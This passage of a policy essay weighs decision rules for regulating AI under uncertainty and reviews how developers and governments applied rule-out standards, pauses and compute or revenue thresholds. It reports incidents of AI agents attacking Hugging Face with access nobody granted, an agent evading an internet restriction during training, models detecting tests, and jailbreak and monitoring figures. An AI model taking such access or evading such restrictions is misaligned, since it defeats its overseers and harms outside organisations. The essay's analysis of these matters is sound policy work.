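He also argues that people can estimate the risk by breaking it into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, its goals conflict with ours, and we suffer the same fate as other species that met a more capable rival. He finds precedents for each step, including programs that beat people at chess and Go, and a system that was trained to sort data quickly but deleted it all instead. He thinks an analyst needs only to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them.

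This is a problem for the rest of his argument. If officials can trust those probabilities enough to multiply them, they can also use them to calculate expected utility, and they don't need maximin. If officials can't trust them that much, the precedents show only that each step could happen.

The third and fourth premises also conflict, because making a catastrophe less likely doesn't count in a policy's favor under maximin. Tokson welcomes SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The Californian bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but extinction would still have been possible, so the worst outcome was the same with or without the bill. Only a ban that everyone obeyed would improve the worst outcome, and Tokson doesn't ask for one.

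### Do Rawls's conditions hold?

Rawls reserved maximin for choices in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. A reasonable person could think AI meets the first condition, given how weak the existing estimates are. If extinction is a realistic possibility, it clearly meets the third.

The second condition fails. AI might make most people much richer and speed up medical research, which matters a great deal to someone with an incurable disease. Chemists can get most of the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria in other ways, but cheap and abundant intelligence has no obvious substitute. Tokson himself accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers expect the benefits it impedes to outweigh AI's harms. The concession is sensible, but it replaces maximin with a comparison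 of costs and benefits.

The remaining argument is weaker and depends on how much value each precaution sacrifices. In the regulator's example, proceeding is worth 100 without a catastrophe and −1,000 with one. Suppose a complete ban is worth 0, and a testing and reporting rule lowers the payoff by 1 whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

| Policy | Effect on the danger | Better than proceeding if the chance of catastrophe is above |
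|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Removes it | 9.1 percent |
| The restrictions in the earlier example | Limit the loss to 200 | 4.8 percent |
| Testing and reporting that works well | Prevents one catastrophe in 10 | 0.9 percent |
| Testing and reporting that works badly | Prevents one catastrophe in 100 | 9.1 percent |

If success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the ban becomes much harder to justify because its breakeven probability rises to 50 percent. But if the effective testing rule still sacrifices 1 unit of value, its breakeven probability falls to 0.5 percent, since a catastrophe would now destroy a more valuable future. Large benefits are therefore a reason to avoid restrictions that sacrifice a lot of value and to adopt effective ones that sacrifice little.

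Measures that sacrifice little avoid the objection about forgone gains, but strict maximin doesn't support them. The testing rule lowers the worst outcome from −1,000 to −1,001, so maximin rules it out. Maxmin expected utility does support the effective version of the testing rule. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 20 percent, the lowest expected utility is −99 with that version, compared with −120 for proceeding without a testing rule.

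The case for these measures then depends on whether they work, and there is little evidence on that. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so the results may not show how they behave in use. An incident report helps only if someone can act on it. Security against theft is more dependably useful, because whoever steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

Emergency powers are harder to assess. A power to halt a dangerous system imposes little burden until a government uses it, but a government might use it against a company it merely dislikes. Winter and Bullock assume that a technology with such major military implications will come under some government oversight anyway, which is a good reason to build competent institutions beforehand. A legislature could reduce the risk of abuse by defining in advance what counts as an emergency, what officials may do and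 when their powers expire.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

*There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) rejects Tokson's assumption that caution would at least preserve something like the present. Cowen, an American economist, thinks Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical technological change. He expects that period to end whatever they decide about AI, so they cannot choose "ongoing stasis". In his view, if they hold back, they will face the upheaval anyway and may get nothing in return.

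This is a serious objection to maximin, because the rule is meant to secure a minimum and Cowen doubts that any policy can. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks and may prolong American leadership, and that waiting may hand the problem to China. He sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

Cowen also thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of such a technology. No one in Gutenberg's time knew what printing would lead to. It contributed to terrible wars as well as to science, yet Cowen would accept it again without hesitation. He responds to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He still supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

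The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog.) Alexander looks for a better version of the argument and rejects three candidates.

One argument for dismissing the risk is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so AI probably won't. Alexander replies that someone could equally count the times a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out. A second argument is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But the number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them, and listing 33 harmless alternatives to a flood, as one councillor did, doesn't make the flood less likely. A third argument treats an unproven danger as no danger. Alexander recalls that doctors said there was no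 evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people when nobody had yet studied the question.

He is right that Cowen's agnosticism is not reassuring. Each path to extinction may be unlikely, but 100 mutually exclusive paths with a 0.1 percent chance each would add up to a 10 percent chance of extinction. The history of printing and fire is also less comforting than it looks, because nobody would be alive to look back on an invention that had killed everyone. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers can warn that a reactor design may melt down without predicting the long-term effects of nuclear power. The comparison supports taking a technical argument about AI seriously, though engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

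But Alexander quotes Cowen selectively. He goes straight from the passage on distant possibilities to the conclusion that "we should take the plunge", leaving out the points about stasis, benefits and China in between. Those points are reasons for going ahead that do not assume uncertainty is safe. Their weakness is that they are forecasts. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict even the medium-term results.

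### The same mistake in reverse

Tokson argues for precaution by appealing to expert opinion and precedents. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 33 percent, says he reached that figure by thinking about the question at length. Neither makes the opposite error of arguing that AI will probably be disastrous because nobody knows what it will do.

Alexander proposes a general rule that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone with a different figure must make a case for it. Someone totally uncertain about AI would then have to give 50 percent to each of three statements: that AI will wipe out humanity with a virus, that it will do so by starting a war, and that it will not wipe out humanity at all. At most one of these can be true, so the probabilities cannot all be 50 percent. The rule is a version of the principle of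 insufficient reason and has the same flaw. If people used it as the starting point for AI, anyone who thought extinction unlikely would have to prove it, but someone who said 50 percent would not have to justify that figure.

A subtler version of the mistake is more common. In his maximin argument, Tokson uses an uncertain catastrophe to justify regulation but leaves out equally uncertain benefits. Cowen does the reverse when he treats the harms as unforeseeable and the benefits as a reason to proceed. Either could be right about AI, but Tokson needs evidence for the catastrophe and Cowen needs evidence for the benefits. Rawls's second condition guards against the precautionary version of this mistake.

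### Is it better to repair the harm afterwards?

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects to the usual method of AI regulation, in which developers list a system's hazards and reduce each one. That method works for software that behaves precisely and predictably. But generative AI keeps changing, and people use it in societies that nobody fully understands either, so developers can't list every possible outcome. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She recommends rules for particular uses, better ways to compensate people when things go wrong, and insurance for unforeseen harm.

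Her proposal has advantages. Rules for an AI that reads medical scans can draw on what doctors know about misdiagnosis, and companies can try harmless new uses without waiting for permission. But Howell's objection is strongest when people don't know what harms are possible. People have already named the most feared AI catastrophes, so safeguards can target them even though no one can say how likely they are.

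Compensation is also limited by what a company can pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to receive it. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $100 million. It therefore has an incentive to count only a hundredth of the harm.

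Insurance could fill part of the gap if insurers were willing to sell it, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they are excluding AI from their policies. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge whether it can insure a new risk, and has trouble meeting five more. Many American businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure, so relying on insurance could restrict AI more than the regulation Howell wants to avoid.

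### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to prepare for harm rather than restrict the technology, but they would do much more of that preparation in advance. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades and remain under human control.

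Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma for governments that can't tell whether this view is correct. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same models, so a single flaw or theft could affect them all. Making AI widely available helps ordinary defenders but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They think a compromise is unlikely to work.

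Instead, they look first for policies that help in either case, such as research on risks, transparency rules for developers, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want governments to cautiously promote competition and open models, and to be ready to change course. Many of their "no regret" policies require little sacrifice and are still justified when Rawls's second condition fails, so the two sides largely agree on them.

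Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. The principle is also hard to apply when one group's freedom puts another at risk, because the people at risk could reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

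Narayanan and Kapoor are also more certain about restrictions than their argument justifies. They write that the effects of AI policies are uncertain even in direction, yet conclude that, with limited exceptions, measures to keep AI in few hands make AI's risks worse in the long run. If the direction is uncertain, that conclusion needs evidence just as much as the claim that such measures would help.

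The case for resilience depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that AI will probably begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and then overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Resilience would come too late if that happened before schools, hospitals and power companies had strengthened their defences.

The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove itself reliable in minor tasks long before anyone gave it access to important ones, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access nobody had given them. However, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

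Two months before that attack, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's dangers justify exceptional controls. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a measure is by how many of three features it has: it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them.

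Their main practical argument is that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies gains little time unless governments keep extending the restrictions, perhaps to open models and published research. They accept that outside testing before release could give defenders useful time. They admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, because it is bad at the routine legislation, funding and coordination required. This weakens their case, because a government that can't build resilience may have to choose between a worse policy and none.

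### Who has to prove what?

Deciding who bears the burden of proof can settle whether to restrict an AI system before anyone examines the evidence. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden loses, so the system goes ahead if regulators must prove it dangerous but not if developers must prove it safe.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard, because legislation based on a poor understanding might do more harm than good. They also wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

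Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and publish selectively. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the industry. As with the dam, a record without disasters may also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986.

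Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to label food. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

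The distinction is useful, but some process rules are burdensome. A company can register a model in an afternoon, whereas an outside assessment may take months. If the company can't release the model until the assessment is finished, the rule works like a temporary ban. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these steps, but we can infer little from those promises about the burden on smaller developers.

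They also accuse five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect, and compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the recommendation is wrong. Companies can also benefit from stressing AI's dangers. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that this may help industry leaders persuade regulators that only they can manage those dangers.

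The two groups' positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended transparency, incident reporting and possibly a register of capable models, though they left the role of regulators vague. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), to which Bommasani contributed, uses a broader definition of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as well as observed harm. It also recommends having outsiders check companies' claims. Narayanan, another of the 17, called for "evidence-seeking policies" in *AI as Normal Technology*.

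There is still no agreement on how much evidence would justify a burdensome restriction. If the regulator in the example had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, she would have to let the technology proceed at a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, even though the expected value is −340 for proceeding and −44 for restricting. The standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so it should be low for a reporting rule and much higher for a ban.

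Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would specify which policies to adopt if particular findings emerge, such as evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues dismiss the proposal as too vague to use, and it was too vague in 2024. But people who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does, and they will find it easier to agree before they know whose company the finding would affect.

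## How have AI developers and governments decided without settled evidence?

In 2023 AI companies began to decide in advance what they would do if their models became dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does much the same. The companies later found that they often couldn't tell whether a model had one of these abilities, so they also needed a rule for doubtful cases.

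### Safeguards unless the danger is ruled out

AI developers and governments have both used a rule-out standard, under which a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that a dangerous capability is absent. Anthropic describes its 2025 policy as requiring stronger protections if a model has reached a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one. A developer that waited for proof of danger would give only ordinary protections to a model whose capabilities were uncertain.

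A developer can err by putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model or by releasing a dangerous one without enough protection. A rule-out standard makes the first error more common and the second less common. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At 5 percent, the safeguards will probably prove unnecessary, but they prevent an expected loss of 2.5 at a cost of 1.

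"Ruled out" should therefore mean that the chance of danger is below the breakeven probability. A phrase like "sufficiently far below" doesn't give that figure, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard is.

To lift the safeguards, a developer needs its model to fail a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, and dangerous models pass 99 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a failure reduces the chance of danger to about 0.1 percent. But as AI improves, more harmless models pass. Once 90 percent of them do, a pass raises the chance of danger only to about 11 percent. The developer then can't rule out danger for most of its models, even though most are harmless.

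In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on those assessments alone.

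### Two decisions about biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

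The standard did not cover every new model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, improved less on the same tests, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

The new protections were fairly narrow. Separate AI models read requests and answers in real time and blocked certain information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to make it much harder to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which slows theft because the weights are very large files.

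Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing costs, but accepted that its filters would block some legitimate work. Even an accurate filter can block many legitimate users when attackers are rare. Suppose a million people a day ask about biology and 10 of them want to build a weapon. A filter that stops 9 of those 10 and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the others would block about 1,000 innocent people a day. Anthropic therefore lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, which reduces the amount of legitimate work blocked while keeping the filters in place for everyone else.

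Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It could also change the standard itself, and that same month it revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it shows that a company can meet its own standard partly by reducing what the standard covers.

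OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical danger, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, and called the rating precautionary. The rating activated extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

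*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that the system performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models such as o3. If so, the new rating may reflect a change in OpenAI's caution more than a jump in ability. The post also called the company's "High" security standard so vague that outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met it. This is a serious weakness because a developer can announce a high danger rating without outsiders knowing how much protection it brings. OpenAI used almost the same words in its GPT-5 documentation to explain why it was again treating a model as High without definitive evidence.

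### What a laboratory trial found

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a trial of that generation of models with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave some participants AI models and let the others use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI.

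In the group with AI, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Because so few people finished, the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a modest one. If AI had tripled the completion rate from 6.6 to 20 percent, only around 1 trial in 4,000 would have four or fewer people finishing in a group of 77, about half the participants. If AI had raised the rate to 10 percent, about 1 trial in 10 would. The smaller increase would still matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

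The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, which makes it less likely that Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had reached its threshold. But those thresholds covered more than the trial tested. Anthropic was also concerned about people with undergraduate science degrees, who may be better than novices at using a model's advice. And the participants were doing harmless exercises, whereas an attacker might keep trying for years.

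The trial does not show that either company was wrong to act in 2025, since a precaution can be justified even if the danger turns out to be absent. The companies would have been wrong if the chance of danger, on the evidence they had then, was below their breakeven probability. Nobody can check that without knowing how much they expected the safeguards to cost and how much harm they expected to prevent.

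By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial, both companies had released newer models, and the trial provides little evidence about those. This delay is why a rule-out standard tends to be hard to reverse in biology. *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report by TuttoTech, describes Anthropic's view that the available tests could neither rule out a high biological risk nor prove one.

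### Astra and the Critical threshold

Researchers can settle doubts about hacking much faster, because they can let a model attack real software on isolated machines. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a forthcoming model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

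- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Before it knew whether Astra could do either, OpenAI required stricter isolation and monitoring, and stopped any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

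On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

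A developer that had waited for this evidence would have worked on a Critical model for 25 days under weaker controls. Astra is therefore the clearest case so far of a rule-out standard working as intended. One success doesn't show how often the standard leads to false alarms, though a false alarm does less harm when the doubt lasts weeks instead of years.

OpenAI applied the same logic on a much shorter timescale to the agents it was training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that when automated monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored activity. It also warned that extra checks on Astra would sometimes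 interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems.

Although Astra was considered dangerous, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it, and at first offered the most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's test of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success and nothing else stood in the way, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on other safeguards, such as filters and the detection of suspicious accounts.

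OpenAI also placed decoy targets in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Good behaviour in a test based on one incident is also weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test.

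### Promises that depend on competitors

An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular threshold. Like the plan for the Thames, it sets a trigger and a response in advance. But unlike the Environment Agency, whose decisions do not affect how fast the sea rises, a company that pauses may lose its place to a less careful rival.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate protections in place. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Anthropic's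 chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

The strength of this argument depends on the type of danger. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and a third of the users each, and one company's safeguards make its model only a fifth as easy to misuse as the others. If the total danger from misuse would be 100 without any safeguards, that company's safeguards reduce it to about 73. If the company then pauses alone and its users move to the other two, the danger returns to 100, so the pause makes things worse. But if that company had the only model capable of causing the harm, withdrawing it would remove the danger until a rival caught up.

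The argument is much weaker for harm that begins inside a company. Suppose each of the three companies has an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a system during training, with disastrous results. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9 percent, and it falls to about 4 percent if one company pauses and the others carry on as before. A company's own accident would be just as harmful however reckless its rivals were, though a pause could still backfire if it led them to hurry.

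The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees the new version as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but an if-then commitment is valuable mainly because others can count on it. If a developer drops its commitment when it becomes hard to keep, rivals have less reason to make one.

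The new policy replaced the promised pause with regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Goals like this can improve safeguards, but they don't commit a company to stopping if the improvement comes too late.

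*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way for developers to pause when they find a danger without falling behind their rivals. Whenever one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause certain work and the others would pause related work. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Developers would also have more reason to test, because finding a danger their rivals hadn't looked for would no longer put them at a disadvantage. Someone would still need to check that every developer reported its failures and actually paused.

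The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. But neither thought that companies acting alone could solve the problem.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their own work within weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own systems had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

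The August pauses show that a company can pause without having made a binding promise to do so. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But both companies acted after their systems had broken into other organisations, and a good trigger would take effect earlier. They also decided for themselves when to restart. OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements and then restarted its large run, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

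The new safeguards did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. This pause was wider than the previous one, although the incident seems to have been less harmful, so the company had become more cautious or less confident in its defences.

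In November Anthropic used a forecast to declare that one of its thresholds had been met. The threshold is AI doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with the pace from 2018 to 2024. In a stock market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model. If safeguards take months to build, a developer should act on a forecast so that they are ready in time.

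Outside evidence supported the same conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't by itself show that Anthropic had met the threshold, because the comparison uses a different starting point and AI's share of the speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster.

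At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

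This is closer to a real if-then commitment than the August pauses were, because Anthropic announced the condition before the date arrived. But the company will judge its own progress, and nothing obliges its rivals to wait. Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead if it paused for six weeks while the others kept going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and asks for laws that would slow every leading developer.

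### Laws that use compute or revenue

A government can bind competitors as well, but it needs criteria for acting that companies can foresee and courts can check. The American government acted without such criteria in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had spent two months restricting advanced models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. Such powers let officials respond to dangers that no law describes, but developers can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen.

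Legislators have mostly based their rules on things that are easier to measure than danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine developers from August 2026.

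A developer can estimate this figure before training begins. A common approximation for the number of operations is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so that model is covered.

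The weakness of a compute limit is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a model at the limit with an eighth of the compute. Developers can also improve a model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. A small model designed for biology may also be more dangerous if misused than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

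The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute limit as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds the limit can try to show that the model poses no such risk. For large models, the law therefore works like a rule-out standard, because exceeding the limit puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Some American states also base developers' duties on company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue condition, and Illinois lawmakers have also tied duties to developer size.

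Revenue is a fairly good measure of who can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and remain below the revenue limit. Such companies may also gain less from the exemption than legislators intended. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that the limits spare them heavier compliance burdens.

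| What sets off the duty | When a developer knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient or specialised models, and abilities added after training |
| Revenue | From its accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Results of capability tests | After some or all of the training | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |

California applies its strictest duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. Requiring both spares more harmless developers than requiring one would, but it misses any danger from a developer that falls below either threshold. It misses dangers from small biological AI tools, for example, because these usually need far less compute than a leading chatbot, and many come from university laboratories that earn no revenue from them.

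These gaps are tolerable in a law that mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, because those duties do little harm if they prove unnecessary. The gaps would matter much more if regulators had the powers Amodei wants for them, which include blocking the training or internal use of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. Regulators couldn't use revenue to justify blocking a model, and they could use compute for little more than identifying which models to examine. They would have to rely on tests of what a model can do, so they would face the same doubtful cases as the companies.

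Amodei has also proposed a delay that doesn't require measuring danger. After training a model that advances its capabilities, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help develop more powerful successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait would give people time to examine every such model, including those that looked safe in early tests. It would offer less protection against a model that causes harm while people are examining it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
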